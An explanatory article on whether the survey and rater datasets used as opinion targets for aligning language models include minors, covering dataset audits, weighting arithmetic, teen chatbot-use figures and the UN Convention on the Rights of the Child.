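# Including children and adolescents in the opinion targets used to align AI models

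## Opinion targets and why minors matter to them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Alignment is the work of making that text fit human intentions and values. In one family of alignment methods, researchers collect answers from a group of people, then train or test a model on how closely its answers match. The collected answers are an opinion target, as are people's collected ratings of a model's replies. The people whose opinions the target should represent are its reference population.

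Survey panels and pools of paid raters commonly exclude minors, meaning everyone under 18. But minors use chatbots in large numbers, at least in the countries with data on their use.

### From a survey question to a target

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the procedure in full. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and called the resulting dataset OpinionQA. For each question they added up the respondents' answers, using weights that correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. If w_h is the weight of respondent h, and F(h,q) is that person's answer to question q, the target for the question is

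D(q) = Σ w_h F(h,q), with the weights summing to 1.

The result is a list of shares, one per answer option. To get the matching list from a model, they gave it the same question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. They excluded the "refused" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

For example, in February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults what impact AI will have on society over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% chose the middle option, "equally positive and negative". Another 4% expected a very positive effect, 12% expected a somewhat positive one, 20% chose each of the two negative options, and 13% were not sure. These six percentages are an opinion target. A model that puts a probability of 0.90 on "equally positive and negative" and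 0.02 on each of the other options would pick the most popular answer but still miss the target badly. Its total variation distance from the target would be 0.59. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Total variation does not depend on the order of the options. If everyone in a population answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" score as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues give this example, and they therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each step between neighbouring options as one unit. For a question with N options, they divide that distance by N − 1 and subtract the result from 1 to get the alignment score, so a perfect match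 scores 1.

They tested nine models this way. On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change, and tuning on human feedback tended to widen the gap. One tuned model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but the method still works on any model that exposes its answer probabilities. Santurkar and colleagues offered the dataset as a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, partly because matching US opinion exactly may not be desirable for a given product.

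### Distributional pluralism and its missing term

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the aim behind such targets its usual name. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for any prompt x, it is as likely to give response y as that population is:

P_model(y|x) ≈ P_population(y|x)

Under Overton pluralism, a model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers, even those that few people hold. Under steerable pluralism, its answers faithfully reflect one perspective or group that a user or developer specifies.

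The case for matching a population's opinion shares is strongest when the model has to stand in for that population, such as when researchers pilot a survey on it before paying for human respondents. The case is weaker for a general chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that matches these shares gives common opinions more often even when they are harmful, and that many open-ended questions have no response frequencies to match. They knew of no training procedure designed to make a model match opinion shares, though they thought training on survey data was promising. They also presented early evidence that standard alignment methods may make models match them less closely.

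The right-hand side of the formula has no value until somebody names the population. Sorensen and colleagues raise this themselves, asking of a general system like ChatGPT, "who is the target distribution?" Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, build the missing term into the notation:

P_M(y|x,g) ≈ P_H(y|x,g)

A review of 70 works separates the decision about what a model should do with disagreement from the decision about whose preferences count. It treats a national average and an estimate for one age group as different targets, even when both come from the same survey. Only 29 of the works specified both an objective and an empirically grounded human reference clearly enough to be classified. Some of the others dealt with values, roles or online communities instead.

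Age shows how much the choice can matter. A few months before the adult survey, Pew asked 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 the same question about AI's impact on society, with the same answer options (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

| Impact of AI on society over the next 20 years | US adults, February 2026 | US teens 13–17, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 4% | 11% |
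| Somewhat positive | 12% | 20% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 34% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 18% |
| Very negative | 20% | 8% |
| Not sure | 13% | 8% |

The total variation distance between the columns is about 0.19. Excluding "not sure" answers, teenagers' answers averaged about half a step closer than adults' to the positive end of the five-point scale. A model that matched the adult column perfectly would therefore be measurably wrong about teenagers, and vice versa. Some of the difference may come from the four months between the surveys, or from Pew recruiting the teenagers through their parents, so 0.19 is a rough figure. It also comes from a single question, and the gap may differ on others.

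"US adults", "US residents aged 13 and over" and "US teenagers" each yield a different set of numbers, and calculation can't settle which group to use. A loose label can hide the fact that someone made this choice. Santurkar and colleagues write of the general US populace, although Pew's panel represents adults. Because the panel included people aged 65 and over, the audit could show that the models matched their opinions poorly, but it could not have found the same problem for 15-year-olds.

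Specifying the group still leaves uncertainty, because every target is an estimate. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for all adults, 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 3.3 points for the teenagers. A separate target for 13-year-olds, or for 13-year-old girls, would be based on fewer respondents and therefore be noisier.

### Minors as constituents and minors as users

Minors bear on an opinion target in two ways, which discussions of "including young people" easily run together.

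Minors can be constituents, meaning members of the population whose opinions the target reproduces. A 15-year-old is a constituent of any target for "people in the United States", even if she has never used a chatbot. Surveys of adults already count non-users. In Pew's February survey, 2,502 of the 5,119 adults did not use chatbots, and Pew counted their views on AI along with everyone else's. Low use in an age group would be a poor reason to leave it out, unless the builder has deliberately defined the reference population as chatbot users.

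Minors can also be users, and then the concern is how the model behaves toward them. A distribution of opinions does not settle which requests the model should decline when the user is or may be 13, how it should explain things, or when it should suggest bringing in an adult.

The two problems need different remedies. If the opinion target leaves out minors, the developer needs to ask them for their opinions and give their answers a weight. If the model serves young users badly, the developer needs rules for how the model treats them and tests on the kinds of conversation they have. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. A developer could add thousands of teenagers' answers to a target and still release a model that talks to a 13-year-old as if to a 40-year-old. Another could write careful rules for under-18 accounts but take every opinion behind the model's ordinary answers from adults.

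A model could detect a young user and switch to the distribution of teenagers' opinions. This is steering to a subgroup, and it has the same weakness that Sorensen and colleagues identified in proportional matching. A teenager who asks about a crash diet is badly served by an answer drawn at random from other teenagers' opinions on crash diets.

Even when minors are treated as constituents, adding them to the pool does not show that a model matches them. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where people choose option A with probability 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the pooled share of 0.5 exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. Since 13- to 17-year-olds would make up a small part of most national pools, a model could be quite wrong about them and lose very little on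 the pooled score. Showing that a model represents minors requires a separate comparison with their own answers.

### How many minors use chatbots

Teenagers in the United States are about as likely as young adults to use chatbots, and much more likely than adults overall. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds use chatbots and 28% use them daily. The adult figures below come from Gottfried and colleagues and, for daily use by age, from Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*.

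| US age group | Survey date | Use chatbots | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Autumn 2025 | 57% | 24% |
| 15–17 | Autumn 2025 | 68% | 31% |
| All 13–17 | Autumn 2025 | 64% | 28% |
| 18–29 | February 2026 | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | February 2026 | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | February 2026 | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | February 2026 | 23% | 7% |
| All adults | February 2026 | 49% | 24% |

The two-point difference between teenagers and adults under 30 is well within the margins of error. The questions also differed slightly, because Pew listed Character.ai as an example of a chatbot for teenagers and Gemini for adults. The 15-point gap between teenagers and all adults is too large to be sampling error, and it comes mostly from the low rates among people over 50.

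McClain and colleagues report that 54% of US teenagers have used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Fewer have used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%), where a model's conduct towards a minor plausibly matters most.

Surveys elsewhere reach younger children. In Brazil, Cetic.br's *TIC Kids Online Brazil* (2025), an official survey, found that 65% of internet users aged 9 to 17 used generative AI, which includes chatbots. It surveyed 2,370 children and as many parents or guardians between March and September 2025, according to Cetic.br's *TIC Kids Online Brasil 2025*. Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025) reported a figure of 32% for Brazilian internet users aged 10 and over. The comparison is loose, because the second figure comes from a different survey and its age range includes most of the same children, but it points the same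 way as the American one.

Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, announced its latest research on children's online lives in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). According to the trade news site DIGIT, the research found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, rising to 66% at ages 16 and 17, and that 11% of the whole group have used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

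These percentages are not directly comparable because Pew asked about chatbots, the British figure covers AI of any kind, and the Brazilian figure excludes children who are not online. None covers children under eight. They do show that a builder who defines the reference population as "people who use chatbots" and then samples only adults has left out a group that uses chatbots at least as much as the average adult does.

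### The tasks in order

Someone who has to build a target that ought to include minors, or judge one that claims to, faces these tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Find out whether the dataset contains minors at all, from its documentation, its age records and its sampling frame (the list or panel that supplied the respondents).
2. Establish what children's-rights law asks, above all the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.
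3. Obtain a parent's permission and the minor's own agreement, known as assent, before asking anything.
4. Write survey questions that respondents of each age can understand and answer.
5. Use workshops, panels or assemblies where a questionnaire is too blunt.
6. Decide whether a parent, a young adult or a simulated child can ever answer in a minor's place.
7. Examine the rules that developers and experts have already written for users under 18, which address minors as users and may contain no minor's opinion at all.
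8. Settle whether a child's views or a child's welfare should govern when they conflict. The answer affects which data are worth collecting, so a provisional view is useful from the start.
9. Weight the minors' answers and combine them with the adults', keeping the separate distributions so that others can check the match for each group.

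## Checking whether a dataset includes minors

Opinion datasets are seldom labeled as excluding minors. The age limit usually appears in the documents of the survey or recruitment platform that supplied the respondents, and researchers who turn the answers into a target may not repeat it. An audit therefore has to trace the answers past the paper to their original source and check who was eligible to respond.

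### What to look up

An auditor needs five pieces of information:

1. The sampling frame. A list of household addresses covers homes with children in them. The membership of a paid-task website covers only the people whom the site allows to register.
2. The eligibility rule, with its exceptions. This is the minimum age for taking part, and it can differ between countries within one survey.
3. The youngest age band in the demographic tables.
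4. The ages in the respondent-level file. The auditor should count the respondents at each age below 18.
5. The claim of representativeness, copied word for word, so that anyone can compare it with the other four.

The recorded ages are the best evidence because they show who answered. Eligibility rules, age-band labels and summary statistics can all mislead, as the World Values Survey shows. Academics run this survey around the world about every five years, and several alignment datasets draw on it. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, defines the target population as residents aged 18 or older, but accepts 16- and 17-year-olds in countries where they can vote.

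An age band that starts below 18 doesn't prove that a dataset includes minors. The catalogue entry for the US file, World Values Survey (2024), puts 287 of the 2,596 respondents in the youngest age band, labelled "16–24". But the World Values Survey's description of the same US study gives the preferred sample as people aged 18 and older. The most likely explanation is that the survey uses one set of bands for every country. If so, all 287 may be between 18 and 24.

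The catalogue entry for Brazil's file, World Values Survey (2023), lists ages from −2 to 91 for the 1,762 respondents, with no invalid values. The −2 is evidently a code for a missing answer, so the entry doesn't give the true minimum age. Brazilians can vote at 16, so the survey's eligibility rule would have allowed respondents under 18. Yet the Brazilian entry in the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey* (2021) describes the sample as "18+ aged general public". Because an exception that permits minors doesn't mean any were interviewed, the auditor has to check country by country.

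### Opinion surveys

OpinionQA is easy to check because the youngest of its four age groups is 18–29. Santurkar and colleagues report that Pew recruits its US panel by writing to a random sample of household addresses from a postal service file. Many of those households include teenagers, whom Pew excludes by restricting the panel to adults. Each of the 15 surveys has between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. In their limitations section, Santurkar and colleagues caution that the results hold only for people in the United States and that respondents may give socially acceptable answers, but they do not mention the minimum age.

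The questions can also suggest whether a dataset includes minors. Some OpinionQA items ask whether respondents trust a spouse or partner with money, or whether an employer has passed them over for promotion because they have children. Anyone adding 15-year-olds to this dataset would have to drop or replace such items as well as find new respondents.

GlobalOpinionQA is harder to check because it combines two surveys. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 questions from Pew's international Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Their description of the two sources gives no minimum age for either. Pew supplies 86% of the questions, so the methods notes for its country surveys matter most, although the World Values Survey has the more complicated age rule. Durmus and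 colleagues calculate each country's target much as in OpinionQA but without survey weights, so every respondent counts equally, whatever their age. If a country's sample includes 16-year-olds, the national figure includes their answers, and nobody can separate them without the original survey file.

Outsiders cannot get the respondent file for some countries. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the public respondent files of both surveys to rebuild the answers of particular groups. They could do this for 78.9% of the groups they wanted, and the rest were in 17 countries with no public files. For those countries, an auditor has to rely on the survey's written rule or ask the national team.

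Even where the World Values Survey did interview 16- and 17-year-olds, there would be few of them. The survey's minimum effective sample is 1,200 in most countries. If 16- and 17-year-olds made up 4% of everyone aged 16 and over, a sample of that size would contain about 48 of them, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points on an evenly split question. That is too few to set a separate opinion target for them, so the auditor should report the number of respondents at each age instead of just whether the dataset includes minors.

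### Rater pools

Preference datasets collect people's ratings of model replies, and the respondents mostly come from websites that offer paid tasks. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, to hold live conversations with 21 language models and score the answers. Before the opening survey, they checked that each participant was "over 18 years old". Taken literally, this also excludes 18-year-olds, though they may mean 18 and over.

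The researchers describe their UK and US samples as census-representative, though they do not claim full statistical representativeness because the samples are small and come from a restricted pool of digital workers. This is more candid than most such claims, but the caveat concerns which adults took part. Readers have to combine it with the age check, described elsewhere in the paper, to see that the samples can represent only the adult part of each census.

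An audit can overlook the absence of minors. For the 2026 conference paper *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They recruited participants through the platform Prolific and aimed for a balance of ages. The reference group in their analysis is aged 18 to 30. In the main text they acknowledge having too few conservatives, gender minorities and older adults, but do not mention minors. They also call for periodic audits of which demographic groups dominate the data. Such an audit won't find a group with no respondents, so the auditor has to start with a list of the groups that should be included.

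Sometimes the available information doesn't show whether a dataset includes minors. Kirk and colleagues compare PRISM with three large datasets built from public chatbot use: Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous models, and the conversation collections LMSYS-1M and WildChat. None of the three collects information about users as PRISM does. Given how many teenagers use chatbots, some of the votes and conversations may well be theirs, but no one can count them or compare their preferences with adults'. In OpenAssistant Conversations, 13,500 volunteers wrote the messages, but only 270 answered an optional survey. Their median age was 26, which doesn't show how young the youngest contributor was.

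Second-hand descriptions of a dataset can easily omit the age rule. Ali and colleagues summarise the research behind Community Alignment, a recent preference dataset, as a comparison of 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. An auditor would still need the recruitment criteria for those 15,000 people and, separately, for the people who rated the dataset's replies. The auditor would also need the criteria for the public-input exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI have run, because the term "the public" doesn't specify an age range.

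| Source | Minimum age | Sample | Population named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 18 (youngest band 18–29) | 15 Pew surveys with 2,524 to 10,221 respondents each | "General US populace" |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Pew questions | None in the dataset paper's description; check each country survey | 2,203 questions | Countries' opinions, under the title "global opinions" |
| GlobalOpinionQA, World Values Survey questions | 18, or 16–17 where people that age can vote | 353 questions; effective samples usually 1,200 or more per country | As above |
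| PRISM | "Over 18" | 1,500 online workers | UK and US samples "census-representative" |
| Ali and colleagues | Apparently 18 (reference group 18–30) | 1,095 Prolific participants | US and German participants |
| Research behind Community Alignment | None in Ali and colleagues' summary; check the recruitment criteria | 15,000 people | People in five countries |

### How ordinary words hide the gap

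Most of these labels would mislead only a reader who took them literally, since survey researchers know that "the public" commonly means adults. The labels are more likely to mislead when they are used in a field with different conventions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses World Values Survey answers to measure how well models match people around the world. It justifies the choice of survey by its coverage of 66 countries and regions, more than 50 language translations and several decades, but doesn't list age coverage as a reason. Its "human opinion" includes almost no one under 18, though more than a quarter of the world's people are that young.

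The word "young" causes a related confusion. Santurkar and colleagues describe the paid raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, as predominantly young and college-educated. These raters are young adults, but a developer who reads that description could reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that teenagers' views are well covered. The word "adult" can also be used loosely. The World Values Survey describes its samples as covering the "adult population", 18 "(16)" and older, so a few of its respondents may be 16 or 17.

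A claim that raters match the census can be especially misleading, because it seems to guarantee that minors are included. Durmus and colleagues report that the people who supplied most of their model's human feedback "roughly match the U.S. Census". The census counts residents of every age, but if these raters were all adults, as PRISM's were, they can match only its figures for adults.

Weighting does not correct for the absence of minors. Survey weights adjust each group to its share of the population, which in a survey of adults means its share of adults. The bands 18–29, 30–49, 50–64 and 65+ add up to 100%, so nothing appears to be missing. Weights also apply only to people who responded, so they cannot represent 16-year-olds if none took part.

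The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let m be the minors' share of the intended population, D_M their answer distribution and D_A the adults' distribution. The correct target is

D = (1 − m) D_A + m D_M

Subtracting D_A from both sides gives D − D_A = m (D_M − D_A), so the total variation distance between the correct target and the adult-only one is m times the distance between minors and adults. Suppose the intended population is everyone aged 13 and over, and 13- to 17-year-olds make up 7% of it. On Pew's question about AI's effect on society, the distance between teenagers and adults was about 0.19. Leaving out the teenagers would move the target by about 0.013, which is small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary sampling error.

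A critic therefore can't fairly claim that an adult-only target badly misrepresents the overall opinion of people aged 13 and over, at least on a question like this one.

### Demographic groups that start at 15

Some newer methods can build a target without survey answers. They construct groups from public population statistics and have a language model estimate how each group would answer. For example, Wu and colleagues' method, also called Demographic Pluralism, combines age and gender with whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant to the question. It multiplies the population shares to get each group's weight, then generates a persona for the group with several possible points of view.

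The paper uses two age bands from the CIA World Factbook, 15–64 and 65+. Its appendix includes an unusual and welcome warning that the first band covers ages 15 to 17 and is not adults-only. But an auditor could find three reasons in the method's description why including these ages does not mean the method represents minors.

The education figures describe people aged 25 to 64. Because the method multiplies shares as if age and education were independent, it assumes that 15-year-olds include the same proportions of university graduates and early school leavers as those adults. In an example from Belgium, the largest group is Christian men aged 15 to 64 with tertiary education, which could include hardly any 16-year-olds.

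The persona step narrows the range further. The model has to produce one prototypical member of the group, and in an age band that spans 50 years, that person is unlikely to be 16. Minors therefore count towards the band's weight but probably seldom appear among the personas whose opinions the method collects.

The last problem is that Wu and colleagues score the method on GlobalOpinionQA, where most countries' answers to World Values Survey questions come from people aged 18 and over. For those countries, they are therefore comparing a group defined as 15–64 with respondents aged 18–64. Their more detailed check, which uses individual survey responses, has the same limit because it can match a modelled group only with people who were interviewed.

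The effect on the score is probably small. If a country had equal numbers of people at every age from 15 to 64, minors would make up 6% of the band. With a gap of 0.19 between their answers and adults' answers, the mismatch would be about 0.011. A good score therefore can't show that such a method covers minors. Showing that would require a separate under-18 band, statistics that describe people of that age, and real answers from them to test against.

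### When an adult-only target is enough

A target built from adults is largely acceptable if its label says so. Wu and Bodhwani accept any defined population as the reference, so "US adults" qualifies, and it is the right choice for some purposes, such as predicting how voters will answer a poll. Interviewing minors also brings consent requirements that a small research team may have good reason to avoid.

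A sound one-line label for OpinionQA's overall target might read "US adults aged 18 and over, from Pew panel surveys in 2017–2021, weighted to represent adults; no minors". Later researchers often take the numbers from a dataset and its description from the title, so the safest places to state the minimum age are the dataset's own files and the target's name, where people who never open the paper will still see it.

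Even if an opinion target is accurately labelled as adult-only, a developer who uses it to shape the default answers of a chatbot open to 13-year-olds still needs to justify relying on adults alone. Kirk and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether the choice of population matters. They simulated letting one narrow group pick its favourite model and imposing that model on everybody else, and found that larger and more representative groups of choosers left people better off, especially minority groups. Their data cannot show whether the same holds for minors, because no minors took part.

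Ratings from the youngest adults also can't safely stand in for ratings from minors. Ali and colleagues found that participants aged 51 to 60 rated the same kinds of replies 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did, although age made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. Since age affects some judgments and not others even among adults, we can't tell from the ratings of 18- to 30-year-olds which judgments would change below 18.

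## What children's-rights law asks

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which almost every country has joined, gives children a right to be heard in matters affecting them. It defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. A survey panel with a minimum age of 18 therefore excludes everyone the treaty defines as a child.

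The treaty predates today's language models and contains nothing about opinion surveys. The main UN documents on children and AI don't appear to prescribe a target that matches children's opinion shares, and the legal duties fall on governments. These limits matter to anyone citing children's rights as a reason to survey minors.

### The main articles

Article 3 makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The word "a" leaves room for other considerations. Article 21 sets a stricter standard for adoption, making best interests "the paramount consideration". Article 3 covers actions by public or private social welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, a list that does not include AI companies.

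Article 5 requires states to respect parents' responsibility to guide a child in exercising the Convention's rights, "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The rights still belong to the child. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reviews states' reports on how they apply the treaty. Its *General comment No. 12* (2009) says that as children learn more, their parents' direction should turn into reminders and advice, and later into an exchange between equals. It adds that this change does not happen at a fixed point. So Article 5 doesn't set an age below which a parent's answer can replace the child's.

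Article 12 is the most relevant to opinion targets. It gives every child who is capable of forming views the right to express them freely "in all matters affecting the child", and it requires states not just to hear those views but to give them "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

The Committee reads the condition about capability broadly. States should presume that a child can form views, and the child doesn't have to prove it. The Committee discourages minimum ages. A child needs enough understanding to form a view on the matter, but not comprehensive knowledge. Children are also free to say nothing. A builder who starts a survey at 13 may have good practical reasons, such as the difficulty of writing questions for younger children, but can't claim that the Convention treats 12-year-olds as having no opinions.

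Article 13 protects a child's freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals. The Committee says people often confuse this article with Article 12, the right to be heard. Article 13 mainly requires the state not to interfere, whereas Article 12 requires somebody to respond. A public forum where teenagers can complain about a chatbot lets them express themselves, but it serves their right to be heard only if someone who can change the chatbot reads and considers the complaints.

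### Groups of children, and the matters that affect them

In General comment No. 12, the Committee applies the right to be heard to groups of children as well as individuals, which matters here because an opinion target describes a whole population. Its examples of groups range from a school class to "the children of a country". The Committee acknowledges that age and maturity, on which due weight depends, are harder to assess when children speak collectively, but it strongly recommends that states seek their views anyway. It also says that when a decision affects the best interests of large numbers of children, the heads of the institutions involved should give those children a chance to be heard.

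The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013) likewise treats best interests as belonging to children individually and as a group. It also warns against assuming that one child's interests are the same as those of children in general. A survey of teenagers can therefore inform a chatbot's general policy, but even an excellent survey can't establish what a particular 14-year-old needs.

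The right to be heard under Article 12 has a limit. The drafters of the Convention rejected a list of topics on which children could be heard and settled on "all matters affecting the child". The Committee accepts that the words "affecting the child" were included to make clear that "no general political mandate was intended". This makes it harder to use Article 12 to justify adding minors to a dataset like OpinionQA, which includes questions about spouses and promotion at work.

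How strong a claim minors have to be asked depends largely on what counts as the "matter" affecting them. If it is the topic of each survey question, they have a strong claim to be asked about schools or online safety and a weaker one on workplace promotion. If it is the model itself, they have a claim whatever the topic, because a chatbot that many teenagers use for schoolwork affects them. Treating the model as the matter seems easier to defend, since the Committee wants states to interpret "matter" broadly. But this reading mainly supports asking minors how the model should behave, and gives less support to collecting their opinions on every subject it might discuss.

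### How views and best interests fit together

The Committee sees no tension between Articles 3 and 12. Article 3 sets the goal, the child's best interests, and Article 12 supplies part of the method, hearing the child or children concerned. The Committee calls this step mandatory, so an adult who decides what is best for children without hearing them has applied Article 3 incorrectly, even if the decision turns out well.

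In General comment No. 14, the Committee describes best interests as a right that a child can claim, a principle for choosing between interpretations of a law, and a rule of procedure. The rule of procedure is the most useful for someone building a target. Before making a decision that will affect children, decision-makers must evaluate its likely good and bad effects on them. Afterwards, they must explain what they considered to be in the children's best interests, which criteria they used, and how they weighed those interests against other considerations. The Committee doesn't expect a full formal assessment for every state action, but it wants more detailed procedures where the effect on children is large.

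An assessment of a child's best interests must also cover all the child's other rights. The Committee says that an adult's judgment of what is best cannot override the duty to respect the child's rights. A developer can't, for instance, simply declare that it is in teenagers' interests to know nothing about contraception, because the assessment must include their right to access information.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether a chatbot should stop chatting with under-18s late at night, and a survey finds that most teenagers oppose any limit. The survey doesn't settle the question, because the effect on teenagers' sleep also matters to their interests. But without asking them, the developer might not learn, for example, that some use the chatbot at night because they have nobody else awake to talk to. On the Committee's account, the developer should ask teenagers, consider their answers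 alongside the other evidence, and give reasons for the decision.

That account is convincing about procedure. It is less helpful when the children's view still conflicts with the evidence about their welfare after everyone has been heard. In those cases, "no tension" seems too optimistic.

### The 2021 comment on digital technology

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies these principles to the digital environment, which it defines to include AI and algorithms. The Committee drew on an international consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. It addresses its requests to states, and several of those requests are relevant to opinion targets.

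| Paragraphs | What the Committee asks states to do | Bearing on an opinion target |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Make best interests a primary consideration in the design, regulation and use of digital technology, and be open about the criteria | Minors' answers are one input to a judgment that also covers protection from harm and access to information |
| 16 | Help children participate on an equal basis with adults, anonymously where needed | An anonymous survey can be a suitable channel |
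| 17 | Involve all children in making policy, and ensure that digital providers engage with children when developing products | This is the nearest the comment comes to a duty to ask minors about a model |
| 18 | Consult children online without undue monitoring, and include those who lack access or skills | A sample of chatbot users alone would leave out some of the children who should be heard |
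| 19–20 | Take account of competence that develops unevenly across skills and activities, and ensure that services suit it | A single age limit may suit some questions and not others |
| 21 | Make parents aware of the need to respect children's growing autonomy and privacy | This is a reason to keep a teenager's answers from parents |
| 30 | Collect data broken down by age and other characteristics, and support policy with research by and with children | This favours reporting minors' answers separately |
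| 35–37 | Ensure that businesses respect children's rights | Legal duties reach a developer through the state |

Paragraph 17 is easy to overstate. States should give children's views "due weight" when they make laws and policies about the digital environment. They should also ensure that providers "actively engage with children" and give their views "due consideration" when developing products and services. The difference in wording may mean little, but the Committee's standard for companies is "due consideration". The paragraph also doesn't specify a form of engagement. A company that held workshops and changed its product in response, without ever running a survey, would fit paragraph 17 better than one that surveyed 50,000 teenagers after its product was finished, even though the survey would produce a much better opinion target.

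Paragraph 30 is the best support in the comment for measuring minors' opinions as a separate group. In it, the Committee calls for robust data that researchers can break down by age, sex, disability, location, ethnic and national origin, and socioeconomic background. These data are meant to help governments understand children's digital lives and check whether policies work, so applying the paragraph to training data extends it beyond that purpose. The reasoning still applies, because a pooled average can hide younger children's opinions just as it can hide their problems. The Committee also wants the data to be public and researchers to respect children's privacy. A builder could do both by publishing totals for each age group and withholding individual records.

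The comment also gives a reason to include minors who don't use chatbots. In paragraph 4, the Committee observes that digital innovations affect children's lives and rights even when the children are not online. For example, a teenager whose teacher marks essays with a language model has a stake in how the model behaves.

The argument that excluding minors is discriminatory is weaker. Article 2 of the Convention requires states to ensure its rights to each child without discrimination, and lists grounds such as race, sex, language and disability. It mainly concerns the treatment of some children compared with others, whereas an adult-only target leaves out all children. The Committee does warn in paragraph 10 about automated decisions that rely on biased or partial data "concerning a child", but an adult-only target contains no data about children. The objection would apply more strongly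 to a survey of minors that reached only wealthy, English-speaking teenagers, so a builder can include minors and still create a discrimination problem.

### Recent texts on AI

In the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, dated November 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Committee, the UN children's agency UNICEF and other international bodies acknowledge that the Convention doesn't directly address AI and recommend ways to apply it to AI.

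Recommendation 6, on best interests, covers decisions about the design, development, deployment and governance of AI in the public and private spheres, but makes the state responsible for assessing what is best for the child. It also calls for children's meaningful participation and for due weight to their opinions. Recommendation 8 is more directly relevant to building an opinion target because it calls for a diverse group of children to participate in the "design, development, deployment and review of AI models", as well as in AI policy.

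This recommendation mentions models and their review, so it would cover both choosing a target and checking a model against it. But a "diverse group" need not be a statistically representative sample. Thirty children with very different lives could meet the description, but they would be too few to estimate a country's opinion shares. The recommendation also doesn't specify who has to organise the children's participation.

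The joint statement also treats training language models on children's data without consent as a form of commercial exploitation, so collecting teenagers' existing chats would be a poor substitute for asking them their opinions. It says that businesses "shall" carry out regular audits and child rights impact assessments, which are structured reviews of how a product may affect children's rights. A developer who relies on an adult-only target could use such an assessment to record that choice and its likely effects on young users.

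Version 3.0 of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, dated December 2025, gives governments and companies ten requirements for child-centred AI. Requirement 7 is to support children's best interests, development and well-being, and requirement 8 is to "ensure inclusion of and for children". "Of" suggests that children should take part and "for" suggests that the technology should work for them, which is close to the difference between minors as constituents and minors as users. UNICEF invited comments from adults and children on the first draft in 2020, and for the latest version it drew on a twelve-country study with children and caregivers.

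The officials responsible for freedom of expression at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), the UN and two other international organisations adopted the *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* on 4 May 2026. In it, they call on states to ensure that the views of children and their parents "must influence" decisions on the design and implementation of the digital environment. Influence is a more demanding test than consultation, since a company can't pass it just by holding a meeting. But the clause mentions children and parents together and doesn't explain what to do when they disagree. Elsewhere the officials warn that many children have controlling or abusive parents, and say that parental authority should protect children without unduly limiting them.

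The declaration also calls on technology companies, including developers of generative AI, to make a reasonable effort to give children access to a diversity of views. Distributional pluralism suits this goal poorly, because a child who asks once gets one answer. Overton pluralism fits better because it gives a range of reasonable answers. A company could therefore add minors to its opinion target and still do little to give them access to different views.

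### Who has to comply

Only states are parties to the Convention, so a developer can't breach it as a state can. In General comment No. 25, the Committee expects businesses to respect children's rights and makes states responsible for ensuring that they do, through legislation, regulation and enforcement. A company's legal obligations therefore depend on the laws of the countries where it operates. Where no national law requires providers to engage with children, paragraph 17 gives a company a good reason to do so but no enforceable duty.

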